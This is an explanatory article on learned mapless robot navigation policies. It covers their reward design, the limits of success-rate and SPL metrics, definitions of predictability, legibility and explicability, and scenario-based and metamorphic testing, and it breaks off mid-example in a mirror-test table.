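# Predictability of learned robot navigation policies and how to measure it

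## Learned mapless navigation and what a success rate measures

Mobile robot navigation is the task of moving a robot to a given place without hitting anything. In mapless navigation, the robot has no map and must work out each movement from only its current sensor readings and the direction and distance of the goal. Many ground robots in this field use lidar, which sends out laser beams and measures the distance to the nearest object along each one. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists search and rescue, exploration and service robotics as typical uses of navigation in unknown surroundings.

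The controller in such a robot is now often a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulator. As early as 1995, Sebastian Thrun had a robot learn to drive towards a target object, though it did not try to avoid obstacles. Today's networks do avoid them, and many reach their goal nearly every time. But on the way they can behave in ways their designers did not expect, and this is hard to foresee from the usual test results.

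Classical robot navigation plans on a map. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Motion planning and control for mobile robot navigation using machine learning*, illustrate this with a woman walking from her bedroom to the neighbourhood park. She plans a coarse route from her knowledge of the house and streets, then deals with toys in the hallway or a car at a red light as she meets them. Similarly, a robot's global planner searches the map for a path and passes waypoints to a local planner, which computes the motion commands to reach each one while avoiding obstacles the sensors detect. An engineer can therefore inspect the intended path before the robot moves. An end-to-end learned controller turns sensor readings directly into motion commands, without producing a path to inspect. Xiao and colleagues note that even after hundreds of thousands of training examples, the cause of a collision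 may be hard to identify.

"Mapless" means that the controller receives no map, though other parts of the robot may still use one. Gu and colleagues built a map when they ran their method on a real robot, but only to work out where the goal was relative to the robot.

### A controller with nine inputs

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) built a controller small enough to describe completely. It drives a Turtlebot 3, a research robot that measures less than 20 cm in every dimension. The robot's observation consists of nine numbers. Seven come from lidar beams spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, each giving the distance to the nearest object up to one metre. The other two are the angle and distance to the goal.

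The inputs pass through two hidden layers of 16 units each. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer has three outputs, one per action: move forward 5 cm, turn left 30 degrees on the spot, or turn right 30 degrees on the spot. The robot carries out the action with the highest output, then reads its sensors again.

A function like this, from observations to actions, is called a policy. This one is deterministic, so the same nine input numbers always produce the same action. It also has no memory, and its inputs don't show whether the robot has already tried a corner. The network has fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, few enough to print on a page, but a person couldn't tell from reading them which way the robot will turn when a chair leg appears ahead.

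### What the reward pays for

Reinforcement learning sets those numbers. The robot acts in a simulator, and after each step the training program issues a score, the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions which lead to a high total reward become more likely, over as many as 100,000 practice runs in this case. The designers' influence on behaviour runs largely through the reward, so its formula deserves a close look. For the Turtlebot it is

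reward per step = 3 × (distance to goal before the step − distance after it) − 0.001

with an extra +1 when the robot arrives and −1 when it collides.

In a successful run that starts 4 m from the goal, the rewards for changes in distance add up to 3 × 4 = 12, with distance in metres. The route doesn't affect this sum, because the robot regains whatever it loses by backing away when it comes closer again. Arrival adds 1 and each step subtracts 0.001, so the total is 13 − 0.001 × the number of steps. At 5 cm a step, the robot needs at least 80 steps. A fairly direct run of 100 steps earns 12.90, while a run of 150 steps, with a long detour or a good deal of turning, earns 12.85, which is less than half a percent lower.

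That sum somewhat overstates the slow run's relative value, because training normally discounts later rewards. Amir and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward worth one percent less for every step of delay. If the robot approaches the goal at an even pace, the 100-step run is then worth about 7.9 and the 150-step run about 6.4, so the reward favors the faster run. But it still leaves much of the robot's behavior unspecified. If a box stands halfway to the goal and the routes around its left and right sides are mirror images, both earn the same reward. Clearance doesn't affect the reward unless the robot collides with something, and the collision penalty equals the reward for getting 33 cm closer to the goal (though a collision also ends the run, which prevents the robot from earning more).

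Rewards of this form are common. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same distance term and no penalty per step, so without discounting, practically every successful run from the same starting point earns the same total reward. Some designers add terms for clearance or smooth steering. Gu and colleagues object that these terms need balancing against each other, and that the result may not carry over to environments unlike the one used for training.

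An open-ended reward can produce policies that behave differently but have similar success rates. Amir and colleagues used three learning algorithms with 52 random seeds each and kept five versions per seed. All 780 policies had a success rate of at least 96% in training, which gave no reason to prefer one to another. Yet even among policies trained with the same reward, some took short routes close to obstacles while others took longer routes and kept a wide margin. A mathematical check over whole sets of sensor readings showed that all but two of the 780 policies break at least one rule against colliding or turning endlessly.

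### Success rate and path efficiency

The success rate is the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its goal without collision, but papers define success differently. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended counting a run as a success only if the robot signals that it has finished within twice its body width of the goal. They measured that distance along the shortest walkable path, because a wall can separate the robot from a goal that is close in a straight line. They counted contacts with obstacles separately, so a robot that scrapes a door frame and still arrives may succeed in one paper and fail in another. The radius also varies, with 0.2 m used in *DD-PPO* (2019) and 0.36 m in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022).

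Success alone does not separate a direct route from a ramble, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second score, success weighted by path length, or SPL. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took, with 1 as the maximum, and SPL is the average over all runs:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path taken. The score is strict for a mapless robot, which can only get a 1 by matching a planner that has the map. It also gives very different robots the same score. A robot that fails half the time and otherwise takes the shortest path gets 0.5, and so does one that always arrives but takes a path twice as long as necessary.

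*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes further weaknesses. A robot that drives 30 m and stops just outside the goal radius gets the same 0 as one that never moves. Turning on the spot adds nothing to the path length, so a Turtlebot could spin full circle before every forward step and still get a perfect score if it reached the goal. The third weakness concerns predictability. If a robot drives almost the same path every time but its stopping point varies by a few millimetres either side of the goal radius, its scores jump between nearly 1 and 0. Different behaviour can also get identical scores, as when a robot goes left round a box on one run and right on the next, and the two ways are equally long.

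Later scores fix some of this. SoftSPL, from *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, replaces binary success with the fraction of the distance to the goal that the robot covered. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) compares times instead of path lengths, because a robot that can steer through a curve may be quicker on a slightly longer path, and because pausing and pivoting then lower the score. Both measures still reduce each run to one number and average the results, which discards the shape of the path.

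An average success rate can hide large differences in behaviour. The clearest examples come from robot arms. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compares policies run by run. Two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20. The first policy's failures were mostly missed grasps or drops. The second picked up the bar all 20 times, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. Someone working next to the arm would want to know which policy it was running. Successful runs also varied. One policy pushed a bowl into place in 4 seconds on one run and in 15 on another, after hovering back and forth above it. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but in none of 8 from the same starting positions after somebody reorganised the laboratory. Similar drops also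 occur in navigation.

### Where learned navigation stands in 2026

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a wheeled robot with far more detailed sensing than the Turtlebot's. Its lidar casts 1,200 rays over 270 degrees, and the policies control its speed continuously up to 3 m/s. Four programs generated the training maps. The first scatters obstacles over open ground, the second builds mazes, the third lays out irregular passages that meet at odd angles, and the fourth fits tiles together into warehouses, caverns and labyrinths. Each test used 1,000 maps per generator, and the results are averages over three training runs.

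A policy trained only on maps with scattered obstacles reached the goal on 99.5% of such maps but on 3.3% of mazes. In nearly all the failed maze runs, it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. Training on all four kinds of map brought the average success rate to 91.5%. A success rate therefore depends on both the policy and the maps it is tested on, and it can fall sharply when those maps change.

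A second experiment compared the plain policy, which has no memory beyond its last three scans, with variants that had more information. It also tested a classical path follower, which steers at a fixed speed towards a point half a metre ahead on a path that a planner computed from the map.

| Controller | Uses a planned path when driving | Success on mazes | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | no | 70.3% | 90.2% |
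| Policy with memory | no | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Policy that receives the next waypoints | yes | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Path follower at 1.0 m/s | yes | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Path follower at 2.0 m/s | yes | 0.8% | 24.9% |

The plain policy thus does worse than a simple classical controller that has a map and drives slowly. Even the 90.2% depended partly on a map, because the training reward in this experiment measured progress along the planner's path. The learned policies' advantage is speed. They brake before tight passages, which the path follower cannot do, and with waypoints they finish a successful run in about half the follower's time. The follower travels only 2% farther than the planned path, compared with 23 to 28% for the two policies without waypoints.

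Mazes stay hard even with more training maps because a robot in a dead end has to drive away from the goal, perhaps for a long stretch, and the plain policy's observation contains no record of which corridors it has tried. The policy from the first experiment that had trained on all four kinds of map ran out of time on 19.1% of the mazes and collided on 4.2%, so it had learned to avoid crashes but not to commit to a detour. On a real robot in a maze-like course, the same policy entered a dead end, came out, drove into it again and never reached the goal. The policy with memory went in once and then found its way, although a single run of each policy is weak evidence.

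In another 2026 test, Gu and colleagues measured a lower success rate, 71.3%, for a learned mapless policy on 100 difficult maps from BARN, a benchmark of tightly cluttered courses. The policy collided in 7.7% of runs and timed out in 21.0%. Their own method, which also works without a map and picks intermediate goals by a readable scoring rule, succeeded in 88.3%.

Suppose a designer has a Turtlebot policy with a measured success rate of 96%. The designer knows how often the robot reached its goal in the test rooms, from the starting points used there. The designer can't tell from the success rate whether the robot will pass a box on the left or the right, how closely it will pass, whether it would take the same route tomorrow, or what it did in the other 4% of runs. How much of the robot's behaviour could the designer have described in advance, and how could that be measured?

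## What it means for a controller to be predictable

The designer of the Turtlebot policy can forecast the robot's next action perfectly by running the nine input numbers through the network. A cleaner who watches the same robot roll towards a box doesn't have those numbers and may guess wrong. Whether the robot is predictable therefore depends on who makes the forecast, what they know, what they want to forecast, in which situations, and how close the forecast has to be. A claim about predictability that leaves any of these five parts open can be true of a robot on one reading and false on another.

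| Part of the claim | Claim about the designer | Claim about the cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | The designer | A cleaner who has watched the robot for a week |
| From what information | The network and the exact sensor readings | The robot's movements so far and the room it is heading for |
| Which quantity | The next action | The side on which it will pass a box |
| Over which situations | Any observation | One corridor with boxes standing in it |
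| Within what tolerance | Exactly right every time | Right in 19 runs out of 20 |

The claim about the designer is true of every deterministic policy, but it is little help in predicting how the robot will behave in a building, because the designer doesn't know in advance which readings the robot will get. To forecast a run of 100 steps, the designer would need the position of every obstacle and the exact effect of every wheel movement, since a small error at step 10 changes the readings at step 11. The claim about the cleaner is more useful, but it would have to be tested. The result could change if the cleaner didn't know the destination, or if the corridor had a dead end. Predictability also depends on how much error people can tolerate. A robot that wavers 5 cm to either side of its line is predictable enough for someone pushing a trolley past it, but not for someone who has left it a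 gap 3 cm wider than its body.

### Three properties with one name

Papers use the word "predictable" for at least three properties, and a robot can have one without the others.

Agreement with expectation is how far a controller does what its designers said in advance it would do. For each test situation s, the designers write down a set E(s) of behaviours that would count as expected. Then they run the robot:

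agreement = number of runs with behaviour inside E(s) / number of runs

Evaluators have to write down the set of routes E(s) before the run, because almost any route can look reasonable afterwards. They also have to keep the set narrow. If it contains every route that reaches the goal without a collision, the formula just gives the success rate.

Forecastability is how well an observer can predict what the robot does next from what they have seen so far. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) measures this by having the observer bet at every step on the next action or position that seems most likely, picking at random if several are tied. The robot's penalty for the step is the probability that the bet fails. Suppose a robot reaches a box and the observer thinks left and right equally likely. The penalty is one half at that step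 and perhaps close to zero once the robot has chosen a side. One hard guess in a run of 100 steps therefore hardly affects the total, though it may be the only guess that matters to a person standing beside the box. The paper also allows for an observer who sees only part of what happens, for instance because a wall hides the robot for some of its route.

Repeatability is how similar a robot's runs are in the same situation. One simple measure is the average distance between the paths of each pair of runs. Comparing pairs works better than comparing each run with the average path. For example, if a robot passes a box on the left five times and on the right five times, the average path runs straight through the box. Other measures use entropy, which measures how widely the runs spread over the possible paths.

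A robot that chooses a side at random but turns towards it three metres before the box has low repeatability, yet it is easy to forecast once it turns. If its designers wrote "passes on either side with at least 20 cm of clearance", its behaviour also matches their expectation. Another robot may take the same strange route every time. Its repeatability is perfect, but a visitor seeing it for the first time can't tell where it is going.

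### Predictable motion and legible motion

Much of the research on how people read robot movements uses definitions from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the motion.

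The mathematical models of both rest on an idea from psychology, the principle of rational action, by which people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. Each trajectory ξ gets a cost C(ξ), such as its length, and the observer expects the cheapest one. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, write the resulting score roughly as

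predictability(ξ) = exp(−β × (C(ξ) − C\*))

where C\* is the cost of the cheapest trajectory to the goal and β sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. The cheapest trajectory scores 1 and every detour lowers the score. The formula for legibility is

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here g is the robot's real goal, P is the probability that the observer gives it after watching the robot up to time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the run. The observer finds P with Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in the light of evidence. A goal stays plausible as long as the path so far has not been much of a detour on the way to it:

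P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(−β × (cost so far + cheapest cost from here to g − cheapest cost from the start to g))

Suppose a robot is going to the left of two charging docks. Both docks are 4 m ahead, one 0.5 m to the left of the robot's centre line and the other 0.5 m to the right. The robot can drive straight there, or it can first head for a point 2 m ahead and 1 m to the left and then turn towards the dock. Let cost be path length and β be 5 per metre, and suppose the observer initially considers both docks equally likely.

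| Route to the left dock | Length | Predictability | P(left dock) 1 m ahead | P(left dock) 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.03 m | 1.00 | 55% | 65% |
| Early swing to the left | 4.30 m | 0.26 | 69% | 90% |

Someone who knows the goal would expect the robot to take the straight line, but an observer who doesn't know it still has about one chance in three of naming the wrong dock when the robot is halfway there. A detour of 27 cm lets that observer identify the right dock much sooner, but makes the route less predictable. Another value of β would change the numbers but not how the two routes rank. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the model's prediction that the two properties can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for a robot arm with two targets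 side by side.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. Exaggerating the motion made the robot's goal easier to recognise within that limit, but beyond it the motion confused people and they became less confident about the goal.

In a corridor, people often don't know the robot's destination and mainly need to know on which side it will pass. Bastarache and colleagues therefore treat "pass on the left", "pass on the right" and "collide" as the possible goals and assume that an observer expects the robot to take the fastest path to its goal. Their planner favours legible motion while both sides are about equally likely and predictable motion once one side is much more likely. In simulated meetings on a collision course, the planner showed early which side it would take. Two policies trained by deep reinforcement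 learning swerved later and more sharply, which left the other agent less time to respond. That agent was also simulated, so the comparison does not measure what a real pedestrian would have understood.

### Explicability, and why designers and bystanders disagree

Research on automated planning, where a program chooses a sequence of actions to complete a task, adds a third term, explicability. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a known goal. The paper calls a plan "predictable" if it leaves few possible continuations once it has begun. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, uses the word the same way and gives a score that rises as the number of possible continuations falls. Explicability is therefore close to predictability as Dragan and colleagues define it, and predictability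 in the planning literature is close to forecastability.

A plan can be explicable or predictable without being both. If two ways round a box are equally short, both are explicable, but nobody can tell beforehand which one the robot will take. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a robot on a grid avoids the direct route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who has not thought about the arm finds the detour odd, but can forecast the rest of it after the first step because the robot then has only one way to continue.

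The meaning of "explicable" has changed. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) used it to describe whether people could connect a robot's actions with a task, such as picking up a cup. Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person can name an action without having expected it.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, measure explicability by how far the observer can still make sense of the robot. The observer has one or more explanations in mind, plus the possibility that none of them is right. The model represents that possibility by an agent that acts at random:

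explicability = 1 − P(random agent | behaviour so far)

Suppose an observer is 95% sure that the Turtlebot is driving efficiently to a dock. Under that explanation, the robot takes the expected action with probability 0.9 at each step and each of the other two with probability 0.05. A random agent would choose each of the three actions a third of the time. After one unexpected action, explicability falls from 0.95 to 0.74. After two in a row it is 0.30, and after three it is 0.06, at which point the observer would probably conclude that the robot is broken. The score can recover if later actions fit one of the explanations.

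Surprise also depends on what else the robot could have done. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a route half a metre longer than necessary is more surprising when many better routes were available, and they report user studies that support their model.

An observer's explanation of a robot's behaviour can be wrong, so designers and bystanders may expect different things, especially from a robot without a map. A bystander who can see that a corridor is a dead end expects the robot to avoid it. The designer of the Turtlebot knows that it has no map and that its lidar reaches only one metre, so the designer expects it to drive in. If it does, it behaves as the designer expected but surprises the bystander. Any score that takes the optimal path through the whole building as the expected one would count this as unpredictable, even though the robot lacked the information to avoid the dead end.

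The designer has blind spots as well, since the reward doesn't settle on which side the robot will pass a box.

Expectations also depend on the robot's record. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placing tasks and corrected it when they saw fit. The robot's own plan was right in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. When the motion was predictable or legible, people were more sensitive to poor behaviour from the competent robot than from the incompetent one. They were also more likely to correct the competent robot when it didn't need correcting. In this study, "predictable" meant the short, efficient output of a standard path planner, which assumes that people expect the most efficient path.

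### Do people expect the cheapest path?

*Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested whether people expect a robot to move in the way that minimizes a combination of path length and closeness to obstacles. The study showed 25 people a picture of a two-armed robot about to reach for a bottle and asked them to imagine how the arm would move. They then watched videos of three clearly different motions and said which one, if any, matched what they had imagined. They picked the robot's actual motion 62% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three. The minimizing motion was therefore a fair but imperfect guess at what people expected.

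The result depended on the choice of cost. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the weights so that the robot moved its wrist less and its shoulder more. The motion was still efficient by the new cost, but a new group picked it only 34% of the time, which is about chance. This matters for learned navigation because a reward acts as a cost, and a policy can be nearly optimal for its reward yet look very inefficient to a person. For example, ten needless turns on the spot hardly lower the Turtlebot's reward, but a person may find them very strange. The experiment used a robot arm, though, and people may share a clearer idea of how a wheeled robot should cross a floor.

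Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call the assumption that robot and observer share a cost "convenient but restrictive". They group predictability and legibility under the name behavioural intelligibility, which they list next to safety and an accurate impression of the robot's abilities as requirements for a trustworthy robot. Predictability, in their account, is whether someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate the motion. They measure it as

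M = (1/N) × log p(ξ | g, s)

where N is the number of steps in the completed trajectory ξ, g is the goal, s is the situation, and p is the probability that a model of human expectations gives to the trajectory. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before. M is therefore the average log-probability that the observer gave to what the robot actually did next, which makes it a measure of forecastability. The observer's starting point is what people expect, rather than what they have learnt about this particular robot.

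Pagliarani and colleagues propose building the model p from evidence instead of a cost function. People would show how they'd like the robot to move in a given situation, and a program would fit a probability distribution to their demonstrations. When people step in to stop or correct the robot, the program would lower the probability of similar motions. The result would depend on who was asked and in what setting, so they offer the measures as candidates that still need to be validated with new people and in new conditions.

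Because M is an average, it can hide a rare, surprising action. If an observer gives every action of a 100-step run a probability of 0.9, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.90. If one of those actions instead has a probability of 0.01, perhaps a lunge towards a person, the mean only falls to 0.86. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore ask for separate reports of rare and extreme behaviour.

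### Hard cases

Predictable behaviour can still involve harmful contact, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out. A lidar beam can pass through clear glass, so a robot may drive into the same glass door every time it comes down the corridor. Its runs are alike, and the staff know what will happen. The designers didn't expect the collision, but if they added it to their list of expected behaviours, agreement between the robot's behaviour and the list would rise to 100% and the robot would be just as dangerous.

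Predictability can put people in danger. In their 2014 study, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the robot as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After watching the robot's motions, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half of them stood too close. The link between watching and overtrust was only marginally significant in this small group, but it is a reason not to treat predictability as a safety measure.

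Determinism is also distinct from predictability. Suppose the Turtlebot always takes the action with the highest output, which is "turn left" at one heading and "turn right" after that turn. The right turn restores the original heading and the same nine inputs. Because the robot has no memory and nothing in the room has changed, it repeats the two turns forever, as some trained policies do. After a few turns, anyone watching could easily forecast the next one, but the designers expected the robot to drive to the goal. Determinism is part of the problem here, since a little randomness might have broken the loop. A robot can also be predictable without being deterministic. If it adds random wobbles of 1 cm to a straight path, its path is still easy to predict to within 10 cm.

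A policy might pass a pillar on the left, but pass it on the right if the robot starts 1 cm further over. Such a policy is not robust, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in behaviour. Both routes may be short and safe, and both match the expectations of a designer who thought the robot could pass on either side. But nobody can return the robot to its starting position to within a few millimetres, so in practice its repeatability is poor.

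Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. The robot should pass the pillar on the left if it starts well to the left and on the right if it starts well to the right, so somewhere in between, a tiny shift in starting position must change the side. Predictability depends on where this switch happens and whether people know about it. Staff can forecast the side from nearly every starting position if the switch happens only in line with the pillar's centre, but not if left and right alternate every few centimetres. A designer could also make the robot keep left unless that meant a long detour. This would move the switch away from the middle and make the robot easier to forecast, but some routes would be longer.

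Suppose a delivery robot always stops and turns a full circle before it enters a doorway. Visitors find this odd, and the designers did not describe it. After a week, the staff wait for the circle before they walk through. They can now forecast the robot's behavior better because they know more about it, even though its policy has not changed.

It is risky to assume that people will get used to any robot motion as long as it is consistent. Dragan and Srinivasa tested people before and after showing them 13 examples of a robot's reaching motion. For the more natural motion, the share of correct answers rose from 62% to 77%, and it reached 84% in situations that people had already seen, but it did not improve at the edge of the robot's working area. For an odd motion that spared the wrist, the share rose from 34% to 48%. When the natural motion was among the choices, people who had just watched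 the odd one still picked the natural one slightly more often. The group that saw 29 examples did worse than the group that saw 13. These were single sessions, most of them with videos, so a week beside a real robot might teach people more. A habit that consists of one simple rule, such as a full circle at every doorway, should also be easier to learn than the path of an arm with seven joints.

Predictability is different from interpretability. In machine learning, a policy is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns an observation into an action, while Chakraborti and colleagues and other planning researchers use the word for behaviour that an observer can make sense of. A policy consisting of the rule "at every obstacle, toss a coin and pass on that side" is fully interpretable in the machine-learning sense, but its choice of side is impossible to forecast, whereas an opaque network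 that always keeps left is easy to forecast. Reading a policy can show what the robot will do for a given observation, but to know what it will do in a given corridor, a person must also work out which observations it will meet there.

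## Testing a controller in scenes with a known expected behaviour

The most direct way to measure how often a robot behaves as expected is to fix a scene (the positions of the obstacles, the robot and the goal), run the robot many times, and count the runs that depart from the behaviour its designers wrote down beforehand. The designers also have to specify how far a run may stray before it counts as a departure.

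In a simulator without noise, the Turtlebot's deterministic policy would drive the same path every time, so exact repeats are useless. The designers could instead vary the starting position by up to 2 cm and the heading by up to 2 degrees, which is perhaps how far off a person would be when placing the robot on a mark.

### Five simple scenes

A small battery for the Turtlebot might look like this:

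| Scene | Layout | Expected behaviour | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Goal 2 m straight ahead, no obstacles | Drives straight to the goal | Strays more than 15 cm from the line |
| Obstacle on one side | Box 1 m ahead, mostly to the right of the line to the goal | Passes on the left | Passes on the right or touches the box |
| Dead end | Goal beyond the closed end of a short corridor | Drives in, turns back and leaves | Still inside after 200 steps, or drives in again |
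| Goal behind | Goal 2 m directly behind the robot, no obstacles | Turns round on the spot, then drives | Drives off before it has turned round, or turns both ways |
| Two routes | Wall with a short and a long way round it | Takes the shorter way | Takes the longer way |

The expected behaviour has to be something the robot can do. The Turtlebot turns in steps of 30 degrees, so it can't point straight at a goal that lies 15 degrees to its left. If that goal is 2 m away, the robot can sensibly drive 1.04 m on its original heading, turn left one step and drive another 1.04 m. This path is only 7 cm longer than the straight line to the goal, but the robot is 27 cm from that line when it turns. With a tolerance of 15 cm, this run would count as a departure, so the open-floor scene has its goal straight ahead.

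For the dead-end scene, the designers must decide whether the expected behaviour is a requirement or a forecast. The requirement is that the robot leaves the corridor and stays out, but the designers know that without a memory it may well drive in again. The forecast is that the robot drives in and may not come out, which even a useless robot can satisfy, as with the glass door.

The two-route scene has a similar problem. A lidar with a range of one metre can't measure a long wall, so the Turtlebot can't determine which way round is shorter unless the direction of the goal indicates it. We can fairly expect a robot to take the shorter route only if it can get this information from its sensors or its memory of an earlier visit.

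Designers should report agreement separately for each scene, because the overall figure doesn't show where departures from the expected behaviour occur. In a test of five scenes with 100 runs each, a robot that departs in 35 dead-end runs and in no other scene has an overall agreement of 93%, the same as a robot that departs in 7 runs of every scene. Staff can keep the first robot away from dead ends, but they can't work around the second robot's departures because they occur in every scene.

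### A two-route test from 2018

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, used the two-route scene to test a maze-game agent that had a memory and steered by camera images. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the game put it back into the same maze without moving the goal, so it could return by the shortest route if it remembered the layout.

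Dhiman and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 random mazes, then tested it on two simple ones, each with two routes to the goal. In a square loop, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8 points) over 100 episodes. In the other maze, where the choice did not depend on which way the agent faced at the start, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (±35.1 points). They concluded that the agent did no better than chance in either maze.

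In the square loop, the agent matched the designers' expectation only half the time, but its behaviour wasn't random. It set off in whichever direction it was facing, so an observer who had noticed this could have forecast its route from the starting position.

Other tests in the study fixed or randomised the start, the goal and the maze in turn to see which change caused trouble. With one maze and a fixed goal, the agent found nearly the shortest path from any start. When the goal moved between episodes, the agent returned to it faster than it had first found it, but with detours. In new mazes, the agent returned to the goal no faster than it had first found it. Adding training mazes helped up to about 100, but going from 100 to 1,000 made no clear difference. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the policy with memory that Jestel and colleagues tested coped with most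 new mazes, though on a different task and with a different sensor.

### Failures in easier scenes

When a robot fails in a difficult scene, the difficulty may be the reason. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by testing agents trained on Atari video games in easier versions of those games. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the paddle. In the easier version, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. The ball is as visible as before, but an agent that relied on the paddle now misses it. Another change stopped all the cars on a road that the player has to cross.

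The researchers compared agents and people on 15 games, each with one change. IMPALA, a learning algorithm that handled the changes better than most, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of them. More than 120 people each played one game and then its changed version, and human scores rose on 13 of the 15. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, and could adapt while playing, whereas the agents had no chance to learn from it.

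A navigation tester can do the same by taking boxes out of a room where the robot has already reached its goal. If the robot now fails or takes a stranger route, it was relying on something about those boxes. An empty room can be unusual for the Turtlebot, because all seven beams read one metre there and a policy trained among clutter may rarely have received that observation.

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of five visual navigation models on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. The models had learned to steer by imitating recorded human driving. Each follows a topological map, which in these tests was a chain of camera images that the researchers had recorded along the route. The easiest scene, a straight 3.7 m run towards a cardboard box, was close to the open-floor test. Other scenes included a 28 m loop through an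 office and a 19 m route across a snowy car park.

| Model | Runs with a collision, straight corridor | Runs with a collision, office loop | Signalled arrival in snow | Average distance left in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 1.1 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 10.8 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 4.8 m |
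| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

NoMaD collided in every run in the easy corridor but in only two of ten runs in the office. Few designers would have expected the result in the snow, where all four models signalled arrival in every run, although two of them still had about half the route left on average.

The researchers also added motion blur or sun flare to the images in the map, but not to the live camera images. They tested this in the corridor with GNM and ViNT, the two models that had recognised the goal in all three plain runs. With blur, GNM recognised it once and ViNT twice, and with sun flare GNM recognised it twice and ViNT three times. These differences are weak evidence because each setting had only three runs, so a single run changes the recognition rate by 33 percentage points.

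### Tests that need no known right answer

In a cluttered office, nobody may know which of several routes a robot ought to take. Software testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of telling whether a result is correct. Metamorphic testing gets round it by comparing two runs. The tester changes the scene in a way that should have a known effect on the behaviour and checks whether it does. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned policies, defines such a relation for a program P and two inputs x and y roughly as

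if r_in(x, y), then r_out(P(x), P(y))

where r_in is the relation between the inputs and r_out is the relation that the outputs must then have. Every correct program satisfies a well-chosen relation, but a program that satisfies it need not be correct. For example, a robot that never moves passes every mirror test.

The mirror test swaps left and right in the scene and expects the robot to swap them too. *PRISM* (2026) states the condition for legged robots and other agents with symmetric bodies:

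π(mirrored observation) = mirrored π(observation)

For the Turtlebot, mirroring an observation reverses the order of the seven lidar readings and changes the sign of the angle to the goal. The distance to the goal stays the same. Mirroring an action swaps "turn left" and "turn right" and does not change "move forward".

Suppose the front of a box is 35 cm ahead of the lidar, and the box extends 5 cm to the left of the robot's centre line and 65 cm to the right. The network outputs below are invented.

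| | Original scene | Mirrored scene |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar readings from left to right, in metres | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.35, 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.70, 0.40, 0.35, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Goal | 2 m away, 10° to the left | 2 m away, 10° to the right |
| Output for forward | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Output for left | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Output for right | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Action | Turn left | Turn right |

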